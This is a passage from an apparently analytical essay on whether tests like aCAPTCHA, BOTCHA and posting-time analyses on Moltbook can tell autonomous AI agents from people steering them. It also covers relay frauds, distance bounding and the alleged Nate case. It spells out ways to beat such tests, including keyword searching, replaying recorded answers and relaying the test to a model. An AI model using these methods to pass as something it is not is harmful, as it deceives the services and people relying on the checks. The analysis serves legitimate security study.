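| Longest | 1,124 | 224.8 s | 0.35 s | 11.1 s | 236 s |

The prototype allowed 15 seconds a round, and the agent's median time was 7.1 seconds. An average report should take a person about 21 times the agent's median, and even the shortest should take more than five times the limit.

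Xu and colleagues call the estimate a strict lower bound because it allows no time for understanding or rereading. The true minimum is somewhat lower, since some people read faster than the typical 5 tokens a second and many answers are shorter than 10 tokens. But an unaided person who read twice as fast and typed a two-token answer would still be too slow, needing about 38 seconds for the shortest report.

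The weaker assumption is that a person has to read the whole report. To answer a sample question about which alert tier the laboratory assigned to the anomalous enzyme, a person can search the page for "alert tier" and find "amber" beside it. At the speeds Xu and colleagues use, reading the question takes about 3.5 seconds, typing the search term 3, and reading the result and typing the answer another 3. The total is about 10 seconds, which is within the limit.

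Each of the other two sample questions also shares important words with the sentence that answers it. Searching would probably work less well in later rounds, where the reports refer to earlier findings indirectly. Still, the sample shows that the table doesn't give a minimum for someone who searches the report.

Questions like these are also easier for scripts, because a program can find the sentence that shares the most words with the question without understanding either. Xu and colleagues instruct the model that writes the reports to use synonyms and scatter the clues, and they acknowledge that a script might pass if keywords reveal the answer. In their example, the model evidently didn't follow those instructions closely enough.

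### The security argument

Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that aCAPTCHA is secure. They assume that any counterpart lacking one of the three abilities within the time limit solves a challenge with probability at most ε, a small number. Since passing the test means solving the challenge, they conclude that such a counterpart passes with probability at most ε.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion is practically the same as its assumption. In cryptography, a proof of this form is useful when breaking the new scheme would also solve an older problem that many people have tried and failed to solve. Here the problem assumed to be hard is aCAPTCHA's own challenge, which has no such history. The proof gives no reason to think that ε is small, so the case for the test's security depends on experiments.

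The matching result for genuine agents has a similar form. An agent with all three abilities should pass with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ covers wrong answers and delays:

δ ≤ δ(wrong) + δ(late)

For instance, an agent that answered wrongly in 20 per cent of sessions and late in 10 per cent would fail at most 30 per cent of them. Xu and colleagues leave both rates to be measured.

Under these definitions, a counterpart that shows all three abilities in time counts as an agent however its maker built it, though a forum might judge some cases differently. Suppose somebody adds a component to the paper-ordering script that sends aCAPTCHA's questions to a model and submits the answers. The combined program can pass, then go back to ordering paper by fixed rules and never call the model again. The test correctly detects a model, but it can't show that the model chooses any later message.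 A person can also have a model take the test.

### What the trials measured

Xu and colleagues tested one agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, in 20 sessions. They gave it only a description of the task and the server's address, with no code written for the test. They logged 47 rounds and concluded that the agent completes all three rounds reliably.

Their figures don't support this. They report that the agent kept within the time limit in 18 of the 20 sessions, but this count ignores whether its answers were right. The number of rounds gives a better idea of how far it got, because the server ends a session at the first wrong answer. Each session had at least one round, so 20 of the 47 rounds were first rounds and the other 27 were second or third rounds. A session that reached the third round used two of those 27, so at most 13 sessions got that far. The agent's pass rate was therefore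 at most 65 per cent, and lower if any third answer was wrong.

The count of 18 may also overstate how often the agent was fast enough, because in a session that ended after one round, the agent had only one chance to be late.

A forum could let newcomers retake the test. If an agent had a 65 per cent chance of passing on each attempt and failures were independent, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of passing within three attempts. But impostors would also get three attempts, and nobody has measured how often they pass.

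Xu and colleagues simulated 500 human attempts rather than testing real people. They drew reading speeds and thinking times from ranges based on earlier research, which gave a median of about 250 seconds a round. Every simulated person reads the complete report, so the simulation can't show whether real people would search it instead. Xu and colleagues say that a trial with human subjects would provide better evidence for the time limit.

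aCAPTCHA didn't test any scripts either, arguing that the test's design guarantees that programs without reasoning will fail. Moltbook made much the same claim about its own test, but a program with fixed rules passed it most of the time. aCAPTCHA's questions are much harder than Moltbook's two-number arithmetic, so a similar program may not pass them. Still, trying a simple word-matching script would take little work and would be the most direct way to check whether the questions require reasoning.

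### Setting the time limit

A shorter time limit keeps out more people but also rejects more of the slower agents. Xu and colleagues calculated both effects for limits from 1 to 600 seconds. They estimate that with a limit between about 16 and 89 seconds, more than 95 per cent of agent sessions would be fast enough and fewer than 5 per cent of people would finish a round. Their own limit of 15 seconds is just below this range, and 94 per cent of agent sessions would meet it according to their fitted curve. A 30-second limit would still have kept out all the simulated people.

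A single limit also treats long and short reports alike. Xu and colleagues give a formula that sets each report's limit as a fraction α of the time a person would need. With α at 0.5, and no allowance for comprehension, the shortest report would get 41 seconds and the longest 118. This would give more time to agents, but also to people who search for keywords. A forum with a generous limit would need questions that people can't answer by searching.

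The range depends on the speed of the agent tested, and Claude Code was slower than the theory suggests. In Xu and colleagues' timing model, a language model reads the report in under a second and produces a 10-token answer in about half a second, plus the time to send it. Claude Code took 7.1 seconds, presumably because it also spent time reasoning and preparing web requests. An agent that uses a smaller model or rents its model from a busy provider could take even longer.

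Running in a TEE slowed Bodea and colleagues' agents by 36 per cent. If it slowed Claude Code by as much, its median response time would rise to 9.7 seconds, and more of its answers would miss a 15-second limit. A forum that required both attestation and a timed test would have to allow for the extra delay.

Some agents are slow to answer because of how they work. An agent that checks its email every half hour can't answer an emailed question in 15 seconds, even with a fast model. BOTCHA offers a mode that starts the clock only when the agent signals that it is ready. This is fairer to such agents, but it gives an impostor time to prepare. With a strict time limit, the furniture maker could lose an order for 200 chairs because the dealer's agent was slow.

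The server should also allow for the time messages take to travel. BOTCHA extends its 500-millisecond limit by twice the round-trip time plus 100 milliseconds, so a counterpart with a 300-millisecond round trip gets 1.2 seconds. BOTCHA calculates the round-trip time from a timestamp that the counterpart supplies, so a dishonest counterpart could report a false time to get a longer limit unless the server caps the allowance. aCAPTCHA's server measures the delay itself while the connection opens, which is harder to manipulate.

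Xu and colleagues expect timed tests, unlike the original CAPTCHA, to become more effective over time, because models keep getting faster and people don't. This seems right for people working unaided, but a person who uses a model also benefits when the model gets faster.

### Reusing the questions

The prototype draws its questions from a fixed collection covering five subjects. Each subject has four sets of three reports, and each report has three questions. The server picks one set and one question per report, which gives 5 × 4 × 3³ = 540 possible sessions. Xu and colleagues argue that a large enough number of combinations makes it infeasible to prepare answers in advance.

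However, an impostor doesn't have to prepare for each combination, because every question has a stored answer that doesn't depend on the other questions in the session. The collection contains only 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 questions. Somebody with a genuine agent could record the questions and accepted answers from sessions that the agent passes. If the server draws sets and questions evenly, 100 completed sessions would reveal about 81 per cent of the collection on average. A script could then look up the recorded answers and pass about 59 per cent of new sessions, without a model and well within any time limit.

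A real service could use a larger collection, but ten times as many sets would require only about ten times as many recordings. Xu and colleagues recommend retiring a set once it has been exposed, so the operator has to keep producing new ones. Writing the questions by hand would be expensive. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* notes that Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark for language models, needed nearly 1,000 subject experts.

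Models can write new questions much more cheaply. Xu and colleagues suggest that an agent could write a fresh report for each counterpart, including when two agents test each other. This would prevent anyone from recording the answer beforehand, but no one would have checked whether the question was fair. They propose giving the test to a second model without the answer, and discarding it if the two models disagree. This check adds at least one model call to every test, and both models could still make the same mistake.

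### Requiring a model without excluding people

*Proof-of-Agentness* (October 2026), a more recent design, has a narrower aim. It proposes that services verify "language model participation", meaning that a model's output helps to interpret information, choose an action or produce a response. The paper argues that a person who uses a website puts in time and attention, and an agent uses computing power to run its model, but a simple script can send thousands of requests with very little of either. Requiring a model for every request would make this kind of abuse take more computing power. The paper recommends such checks particularly for actions that use up limited resources or affect other users.

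The definition allows a counterpart to have human help. A person who asks a chatbot to interpret the question and then types the answer has used a model, so that interaction qualifies. browser-use took a similar view of its own test. A reader in the Hacker News discussion asked what would stop somebody from calling a model a thousand times to collect a thousand API keys. Only the cost of the calls would stop them, and that deterrent weakens as models get cheaper.

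This may be enough for a service that wants to limit how many free accounts a script can claim, but it would not be enough for a forum that promises its members that no people take part.

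## Why a person working through AI tools is hard to exclude

A forum that promises its members that no people take part has to decide how much human involvement counts as taking part. People write every agent's first instructions, so a rule against all human influence would exclude every applicant. But if using a model were enough for admission, a person who had a chatbot polish each post would qualify.

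### Degrees of human involvement

The furniture dealer's staff could involve themselves in the purchasing agent's work in any of these ways:

| What a person does | Example at the dealer | What the agent still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the initial instructions | "Keep the showroom stocked for under €30,000 a month" | What to order, from whom and when |
| Sets a particular task | "Order 200 oak chairs from this maker" | How to negotiate and what to write |
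| Approves or refuses actions | A manager clicks "yes" before each order goes out | Everything except whether the order goes ahead |
| Chooses between drafts | A clerk picks one of three counter-offers | Which options the clerk sees |
| Edits drafts | The clerk changes the price in an offer | Whatever the clerk leaves alone |
| Dictates every message | The clerk types and the agent forwards | Nothing of substance |

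The agent generally decides less in each row than in the one above, but there are exceptions. A manager who refuses nine orders in ten has more influence over what the dealer buys than a clerk who only corrects the agent's punctuation. Approval is also a borderline case of steering, because the manager's click triggers the order but the agent chose the chairs and wrote the message.

One reason to set a lenient standard is that a remote verifier can't look inside an agent, which is why Xu and colleagues ignore how it is built. browser-use could be lenient with its garbled word problems because it was offering a free service. In the Hacker News discussion of Secilmis's account of the test, lukasec said a person could even use an agent's API key afterwards, since people could get the same service by signing up by hand.

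A lenient standard also avoids penalising supervision. Having a manager approve large orders is a sensible precaution, and it would be odd to call the purchasing agent a fake because of it. A person can also be involved without being in charge. Xu and colleagues mention RentAHuman.ai, where agents hire people for physical tasks. If the dealer's agent hired somebody to measure the showroom and sent the figures to the maker, a person would have supplied part of the message, but on the agent's instructions.

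The case for a strict rule against human involvement is strongest in research, because researchers can't learn how agents argue on their own from posts that owners have edited. Even approving posts without editing them distorts the results, because an owner who publishes one draft in ten chooses which opinions appear. One reader in the Hacker News discussion thought that genuine conversations between agents would be interesting, but that nobody could be sure a conversation was genuine without controlling all the agents.

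A forum could reasonably admit applicants whose owners only approve messages and exclude those whose owners choose between drafts, provided that the approving owners approve nearly everything. In the admitted cases, the model still decides what each message says. Research may need a stricter rule, and the furniture maker hardly needs one. A forum can announce any of these rules, but to enforce one it would have to detect which row of the table an applicant belongs in.

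### What a pass shows

A test can't tell the forum this, for the following reasons:

1. The checker sees only the counterpart's messages and when they arrive.
2. Any test is itself a message, so a person with a model at hand can have the model answer it.
3. The model's answer looks like an agent's answer and arrives as quickly, because the same kind of system produced it.
4. A pass therefore shows that an AI was reachable during the test. It does not show that the AI will choose what the counterpart sends next.

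The argument can also be put in terms of probability. Let *A* be an agent that chooses all its own messages. Let *B* be the same agent with an owner who lets it take every test and types everything else. During a test the two behave identically, so

*P*(pass | *A*) = *P*(pass | *B*)

and a pass can't make *A* more likely relative to *B*. Suppose that of every 100 applicants to a forum, 70 are independent agents, 20 are people who own an agent and 10 are people with no tools. An agent passes 90 per cent of the time, whoever owns it, and an unaided person passes 1 per cent of the time. On average the forum admits 63 independent agents, 18 people with agents and 0.1 unaided people. The test has removed almost everyone without tools, but there are still two people with agents for every seven independent agents, as there were among the applicants. Making the test harder would not change this ratio.

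The argument depends on the checker having no evidence about what is happening inside the counterpart's machine. An attested program with no operator input provides that evidence, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

Commenters in the Hacker News discussion reached a similar conclusion. One suggested that the test should ask applicants to prove that they are a robot "or have access to one". Another replied that ordinary CAPTCHAs have the same gap, since a person can solve one and then hand the account to a program, yet websites still use them. That is a fair defence of a test meant only to make mass registration harder, but not of one that must keep every person out.

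### Does a person in the chain break the time limit?

Xu and colleagues argue that aCAPTCHA, their timed reading test, excludes a person who uses a model as an assistant. If the person takes part in any step, they write, the delay pushes the total time over the limit. If all the steps are finished in time, they argue, the model must have done everything by itself, which makes it an agent by definition.

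The claim about delay is doubtful. Nearly all of Xu and colleagues' 148-second estimate for an unaided person is reading and typing, and a person who copies the report into a chatbot and pastes back the answer does little of either. In their timing model, a language model takes roughly a second and a half to read the report and write a short answer. That leaves more than 13 seconds of the 15-second limit for copying, pasting and sending, which a practised person could probably manage, though Xu and colleagues didn't time anyone trying it. The forum can't shorten the limit much, because the agent they tested took 7.1 seconds in the median round.

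The claim about definition is correct only while the test lasts. If a model handled all three rounds by itself, an agent took the test. But the session lasts at most 120 seconds, and the server's procedure ends when it accepts the counterpart. A clerk could let the agent take the test, then log in with the same credentials and type every later message. A Hacker News commenter objected to browser-use's test because once an agent has a key, its owner can use it too.

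Xu and colleagues concede part of this. Their list of attackers includes a person whose tools meet all the requirements in time, and they accept that the test can't exclude such a person by construction. They also say that a pass doesn't establish a lasting identity, and suggest adding one with ordinary identity protocols. The forum would then know that later messages came from somebody with the key linked to the pass, but the agent's owner may also have that key.

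### A time limit on every message

A forum could hide tests among ordinary messages. The clerk wouldn't know which messages were tests and would have to let the model answer anything that might be one. Or the forum could set a time limit on every reply, so that a person never has time to take over.

How much this achieves depends on what people can do in a few seconds. aCAPTCHA bases its estimate on people reading 238 words a minute and typing about 40. In 2 seconds, a person can read about 8 words but type only one, so dictation is practically impossible unless the clerk wrote the words in advance.

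The clerk can still steer the agent in other ways. One is to write an instruction the evening before, such as "Don't pay more than €140 a chair, and insist on delivery by Friday". The agent then follows it in every reply, and the clerk spends no time on it during the conversation.

The clerk can also steer with single keystrokes. Suppose the dealer's software reduces the maker's latest message to "Maker asks €145" and offers four keys to accept, refuse, offer less or ask about delivery. Reading three words takes about 0.8 seconds. In the research that Xu and colleagues cite, each doubling of the number of options adds about 0.15 seconds to a simple decision, so choosing among four takes about 0.35 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.65 seconds. The clerk can therefore respond in roughly 1.45 seconds and meet the limit, if the software produces the summary almost instantly and has the four replies ready. Fifty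 such choices over fifty messages are enough to decide how the negotiation goes, even though a model wrote every sentence.

Steering can also work when it arrives late. If the maker sends 100 words, the clerk needs about 25 seconds to read them, and by then the agent has replied. But the clerk can still tell the agent to withdraw a concession in its next message, and a half-minute delay makes little difference in a negotiation that lasts an hour.

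A time limit on every message therefore makes it hard for an owner to dictate live replies, which is of some use to a forum for rapid conversation. It does much less for ordinary posts, because an owner can spend an hour writing the text before starting a new discussion, and the forum has no prompt from which to measure the delay. The forum could require each post to answer a fresh prompt within seconds, but members could then no longer raise subjects of their own.

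### The cost to slow and supervised agents

A 2-second limit would have rejected most of the replies from the agent in Xu and colleagues' trials. The agent missed even a 15-second limit in two of its 47 rounds, or about 4 per cent. At that rate, if delays are independent, an agent would have only about an 11 per cent chance of sending 50 messages without a late one.

The forum would have to tolerate some late replies. If it allowed five in every 50, the same agent would stay within the limit about 98 per cent of the time. But the clerk would also be allowed five late replies, and could save them for the messages that matter, such as those that settle the price, deposit and delivery date.

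Supervised agents would have more trouble. A manager needs about 15 seconds to read a 60-word order, and then has to decide whether to approve it. Under a strict time limit, the dealer would have to let the agent order without approval. This would give the maker weak evidence that no person was steering the agent, but it would also remove a safeguard against errors such as a mistaken order for 2,000 chairs.

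The maker could instead stop the clock whenever the agent announces that it is waiting for approval, but the clerk could use the pause to rewrite the order. To detect this, the agent could send a hash of the proposed order within the time limit, wait for the manager's approval, and then send the order itself. If the hash matches, nobody changed the text during the pause. The manager could still refuse drafts until the agent produced a suitable one, so the maker would also want to limit refusals. Neither measure would reveal instructions the dealer gave the agent beforehand.

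### Relayed identification

Cryptographers have worked for decades on a similar problem, in which a party passes an identity check by having somebody else answer it. *Security of Distance-Bounding*, a 2017 survey by Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, traces the idea to a chess puzzle that Conway described in 1976. A player challenges two grandmasters to games by post and forwards each one's moves to the other, so both receive moves chosen by a grandmaster. The player is sure to win one game or draw both without knowing anything about chess.

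*Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol* (Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio, 1987) applied this to a scheme for proving identity. People using the Fiat-Shamir scheme answer random challenges to show that they know a secret without revealing it. Adi Shamir, one of its inventors, had reportedly said that he could use it a million times in a Mafia-owned shop and the owners still couldn't impersonate him. The paper described how they could do so without learning the secret. While a customer proves their identity to the owners, an accomplice can claim to be that customer elsewhere, forward the challenges to the shop and return the customer's answers. Desmedt and colleagues named this mafia fraud.

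Avoine and colleagues describe how other researchers carried out the attack on British payment cards. A customer inserts a card to pay for something cheap at a dishonest trader's terminal. The terminal relays the card's messages to an accomplice, who is buying something expensive in another shop. The customer's card approves the expensive purchase while the trader's terminal displays the low price. Better encryption doesn't prevent this, because the attacker forwards the messages unchanged and doesn't need to understand them.

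A person who has a model take a test does something similar, except that nobody deceives the party giving the answers. Avoine and colleagues call the version with a willing helper terrorist fraud. The helper gives the impostor what it needs to pass the check, but not the secret key.

Desmedt and colleagues thought the frauds would disappear if the checker could test a unique physical description of the person as well as the answers. A checker on the internet can't physically examine an unknown counterpart. The nearest equivalent is attestation, which examines the machine.

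### Distance bounding

Relaying messages adds a delay because they have to travel further. *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1994) used this delay to detect mafia fraud. In protocols of this kind, the two sides first agree on a secret. The verifier then sends a random bit, and the other side immediately returns a bit that depends on both the random bit and the secret. They repeat this many times, and the verifier checks the answers and the delays. Someone guessing would be right half the time, so the chance of guessing 20 replies in a row is about one in a million.

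No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

*d* = *c*(*t*ₘ − *t*ₚ)/2

Here *c* is the speed of light, *t*ₘ is the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, and *t*ₚ is the time the other side takes to compute it. If the reply arrives after 120 nanoseconds and the computation took 100, the signal travelled for 20 nanoseconds. Light covers 6 metres in that time, which is the round trip, so the card is 3 metres away. Relaying the exchange to a card 5 kilometres away would add about 33 microseconds, which a suitable card reader would easily detect.

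An ordinary time limit is far too loose to rule out a relay. ISO 14443, a standard for contactless cards, lets a card that needs more computing time extend the reader's wait to up to 4.949 seconds, long enough to relay messages across thousands of kilometres.

The computing time also has to be short and predictable. Avoine and colleagues describe a card that takes 100 milliseconds to calculate a signature, with a variation of 0.1 per cent, or 0.1 milliseconds. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so by the formula the estimated distance could be out by 15 kilometres. (The survey prints 30,000 km, apparently a slip for 30,000 metres.) Language models are much slower and less regular. If an agent's 7.1-second reply varied by just 1 per cent, the estimate could be out by more than 10,000 kilometres, further than from London to Tokyo.

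Instead of timing the model, the verifier could time a small chip in the agent's machine. The chip could return single bits quickly enough to show that it was nearby. But neither a person nor a language model can answer in 100 nanoseconds, so only the chip would take part in the exchange. It would give the same replies whether the model or a clerk sitting next to the machine was writing the messages.

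Brands and Chaum left terrorist fraud as an open problem. Bussard and Bagga (2004), in *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks*, extended Brands and Chaum's scheme to prevent both terrorist fraud and mafia fraud. The extension doesn't help the forum much, because terrorist fraud assumes a helper who wants to keep the key secret from the impostor. An agent usually has no reason to keep its key from its operator, who may have created it.

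### People doing work sold as AI

US prosecutors allege that the shopping company Nate presented human work as AI for years. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Albert Saniger, who founded Nate in about 2018 (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Nate's app offered to buy goods from any online shop with a single tap. After a customer chose a pair of trainers, for example, the app was supposed to use AI to select the size, enter the address and payment details, and complete the purchase.

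According to the indictment, Saniger told investors that Nate could do this "without human intervention", except in unusual cases where the AI failed. In fact the automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. In autumn 2021 Saniger allegedly told engineers to build bots to handle some of the orders, after assuring investors that Nate didn't use bots. Nate raised more than $40 million, partly because of these claims.

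Customers had little chance of noticing, because their trainers arrived just as they would have if an AI had placed the order. Trying out the app wouldn't necessarily have helped investors either. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a law firm's review of such cases, reports an allegation that Saniger prioritized investors' orders so that they would go through smoothly. If so, an investor who timed a few purchases would have learned only how Nate handled investors' orders.

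The best evidence was inside the company, where a dashboard displayed Nate's automation rate. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard, told employees to keep the rate secret and called it a trade secret. An outside test of whether Nate had an AI might even have misled the tester. The company had acquired AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but according to the indictment, the technology never became able to complete purchases consistently. Even if a model had answered the tester's questions within seconds, the tester would not have learned whether a person was filling in the checkout forms.

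These remain allegations. Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (2025) reported in December 2025 that Saniger had pleaded not guilty and was free on a $250,000 bond that allowed him to live in Spain. The Securities and Exchange Commission has also brought a civil case. In mid-2026 Quinn Emanuel described both cases as in their early stages, with pretrial motions in the criminal case due in September and a status conference set for 5 November. It also called the matter the first case over AI claims to head for trial rather than settlement.

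## Looking for human steering in a record of behaviour

The record that might have exposed Nate was inside the company, but the furniture maker has its own record of every message from the dealer's agent and when it arrived. A clerk can easily avoid intervening during a two-minute test, but would find that harder over six months. Suppose the agent answers most questions within 20 seconds at any hour, but takes ten minutes or more to answer questions about deposits, and answers those only on weekdays. No single session would show this pattern. From the full record, the maker could reasonably infer that a person handles deposits, though not whether that person writes the replies or merely approves them.

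Researchers have tried to make the same kind of inference about thousands of accounts at once, using the public record of Moltbook.

### Moltbook and its scheduled agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum much like Reddit, but where only AI agents may post. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. Agents debated their own consciousness, founded a religion based on crustaceans and published manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Li tried to find out how much of the agents' behaviour came from people. People could prompt their own agents and, until Moltbook secured its database, post as anyone else's agent.

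Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs continuously in the background on the owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw connects to Moltbook. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent at intervals to work through a list of recurring tasks. An owner who wants the agent to join Moltbook installs a file that instructs the agent to add Moltbook to the list. Each time it wakes, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server, reads the feed and may comment or write a post. The owner can also tell the agent to post at any other time.

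Li reasoned that an agent that posts on a timer should leave fairly even gaps between posts. The gaps should be less regular when a person prompts the agent, because people do so whenever they have the time or an idea.

### Measuring irregularity

To measure how uneven an account's gaps are, Li used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean:

CoV = σ/μ

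Suppose one account leaves gaps of 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours between its posts. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the coefficient of variation is 0.7/4, or about 0.18. Another account leaves gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours. Its mean is also 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 4.6 and the coefficient is 1.16. Dividing by the mean lets us compare accounts that post every hour with accounts that post once a day.

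Li collected 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first fourteen days and calculated the coefficient for the 9,838 authors with at least five posts. Comments didn't count, because an agent can answer at once when somebody mentions it. Li called accounts below 0.5 autonomous and accounts above 1.0 human-influenced:

| Coefficient | Li's reading | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
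| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The remaining 46,094 authors, or 82 per cent of the total, had posted too rarely to classify. Waiting longer wouldn't necessarily have helped, because most accounts soon became inactive. *Form Without Function*, which covers 40 days, found that 92.7 per cent of accounts with at least five posts or comments had become inactive at least two days before the end of that period.

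### Tracing six viral episodes

Li then looked for the origins of six themes that had made headlines. For each theme, Li used keywords to find the earliest post or comment and looked up the coefficient of the account that posted it. Li also compared how common each theme was before and after a shutdown of the site in early February.

| Theme | First account's timing | Share of posts before and after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
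|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% to 4.0% | Started by people |
| "Crustafarianism", the crustacean religion | Irregular | 0.51% to 0.18% | Started by people |
| Promotion of cryptocurrencies | Irregular | Fell by a factor of 2.5 | Started by people |
| Manifestos against humanity | Unclear (0.88) | 0.43% to 0.06% | Started by people |
| Posts about "my human" | Not classified | 17.2% to 4.4% | Suggested by Moltbook's own instructions |
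| Secret languages | Not classified | 0.75% to 0.48% | Mixed |

Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", and stresses that none of them began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four of the first accounts had a coefficient, and few accounts on Moltbook counted as autonomous. Even if timing had nothing to do with who started a craze, four accounts drawn at random from those Li classified would include no autonomous ones about 51 per cent of the time (0.847⁴).

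The falls in popularity don't establish whether people started the themes either. Li's rule counted a theme as started by people if the first account to post about it was irregular or if the theme's share of posts more than halved after the shutdown. But crazes fade on any forum, and posts about "my human" fell by a factor of almost four even though Li attributes them to the site's instructions. The keyword search is also loose. Its words for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the first match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. The account that posted it may have had little to do with the claims that journalists reported.

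Better evidence came from checking individual stories. Li recounts that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on Moltbook.

### Regular people and irregular agents

An agent that nobody is steering can easily have uneven gaps. Li explains that an agent decides each time it wakes whether to post. Suppose it posts with probability *p*, independently each time. The number of wakings from one post to the next then averages 1/*p*, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so the coefficient is

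CoV = √(1 − *p*)

To score below 0.5, the agent has to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. If it posts half the time, its coefficient is about 0.71 and Li's method can't classify it. If it writes several posts in one go and then sleeps, the coefficient rises above 1. People and scripts, on the other hand, can produce perfectly even gaps with a timer:

| Pattern | What chooses the posts | Coefficient | Li's reading |
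|---|---|---|---|
| A script posts stock phrases every four hours | Fixed rules | 0 | Autonomous |
| A person writes posts in advance and a timer publishes one every four hours | A person | 0 | Autonomous |
| An agent wakes every four hours and posts half the time | A model | 0.71 | Unclear |
| An agent wakes every four hours and writes three posts a minute apart | A model | 1.4 | Human-influenced |

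Li acknowledges that an operator could imitate the heartbeat by scheduling prompts, but considers this too inconvenient to be common. That may be true of someone who prompts an agent on impulse. A company promoting a cryptocurrency, however, would probably schedule its posts anyway.

The accounts that Li calls autonomous also don't fit the explanation very well. Li gives the heartbeat interval as four hours or more, which allows at most six wakings a day, but the median account in this group posted 11.3 times a day. It must have either woken more often or written more than one post on some wakings, which tends to make gaps uneven. *Form Without Function* gives the interval as 30 minutes. Moltbook changed its instructions six times during those 40 days, so each figure may be right for a different part of the period.

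If irregular timing revealed human steering, one might expect other signs of steering to accompany it. Li looked for promotional language, reports of completed tasks and exaggerated talk of being an AI, and found no significant association with timing (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04). The X accounts of the agents' owners, some of which had no followers or had names that looked automatically generated, showed no association either. Li takes this to mean that timing, content and ownership capture different aspects of human influence, but the result is equally compatible with timing not capturing it at all.

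A separate analysis grouped posts by meaning and found that irregular accounts dominated the groups full of spam. Li presents this as support for the method. One of these groups consisted of 118 identical posts that began "Karma for Karma". Somebody presumably decided to send them, but they look more like the work of a script than of a person prompting an agent 118 times.

### The shutdown as a natural experiment

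Li relies mainly on the shutdown, since neither content nor ownership offers support. Moltbook went offline after its security breach, for what Li reports was 44 hours, and cancelled every agent's login. Owners had to log their agents in again before the agents could post. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li infers that the accounts with irregular timing were the ones people were steering.

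However, a person had to log in every account, even those that then ran entirely on their own. If an account returned early, its owner was paying attention that day. That owner may be more likely to dictate posts, but may also be an enthusiast who restarts the agent and then leaves it alone to see what it does.

The shutdown also distorts the measurement. Li describes discarding gaps shorter than a second but mentions no correction for the outage. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours for the whole fortnight, except for a 48-hour gap while the site was down. It would have 72 gaps of 4 hours and one of 48, with a mean of 4.6 hours and a standard deviation of 5.1. Its coefficient would be 1.11, so Li's method would label an almost perfectly regular agent human-influenced. The outage would affect the result for any account that posted both before and after it, which probably includes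 many of the accounts that came back within six hours.

The share of accounts that count as autonomous varies greatly with the period. When Li recalculated it over short windows, it was 9.2 per cent for 30 January to 2 February, 47.9 per cent for 3 to 6 February and 39.3 per cent for 7 to 10 February. Li attributes the jump after the restart to scheduled agents resuming before people did, which contradicts the claim that human-influenced accounts returned first.

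Other details conflict too. The start and end times in the methods section are 68 hours apart, not 44, and another passage puts the start a day later. The overall figure of 36.9 per cent doesn't match the 54.8 per cent in the main results. Li also counts 101 comments by four accounts on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline, and *Form Without Function* reports a spike in activity around that date. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and warns that errors may remain. Using an outage as a test is still a good idea, but these results would need recalculating before they could support the method.

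### Too irregular for a timer, too fast for a person

*Form Without Function* applied the same coefficient to the 100 most active accounts that were still running near the end of its 40 days. It counted comments as well as posts, and 99 of the 100 accounts scored 0.7 or above, its threshold for irregular. By Li's reasoning this would suggest a good deal of human prompting, but Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues concluded the opposite.

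Their reason was how quickly the accounts acted. The median gap between an account's actions was under four minutes, and for many accounts under one. The busiest account posted or commented 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Of the 545,833 gaps in the sample, 26 per cent lasted less than a second. The researchers judged this "inconsistent with human behavior" and attributed it to programs that send a batch of messages, pause and then send another. Such bursts produce a high coefficient, as they do for the agent that writes three posts each time it wakes.

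The two studies measured different accounts in different ways, so an account might count as irregular in one and not in the other. The second study still shows that irregular timing alone isn't evidence of a person. It doesn't show that the accounts ran without human steering, since somebody may have written the text for a whole batch and pressed a button. It also doesn't show that a model was involved, since a script could have sent the batches.

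Timing is more convincing as evidence that accounts share an operator. Li found four accounts that had produced about 131,000 comments, 32 per cent of those collected up to 5 February. On the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and almost all their activity fell on one day. Unconnected owners would be unlikely to produce that pattern by chance. Li concludes that one person ran all four, but concedes that there could have been several operators, because the four accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts.

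### What labelled data would settle

Neither study had a set of accounts already known to be human-steered or autonomous against which to check its results. A third estimate from the same weeks has the same weakness. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses posting patterns and owners' profile disclosures to estimate that 15 to 20 per cent of active posters had some human steering. Li's figure is about three times as high.

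Both could be right about the accounts they saw, if Li's method often mislabels unsteered agents. Let π be the true share of steered accounts, *s* the proportion of steered accounts that the method flags and *f* the proportion of unsteered accounts that it flags by mistake. Then

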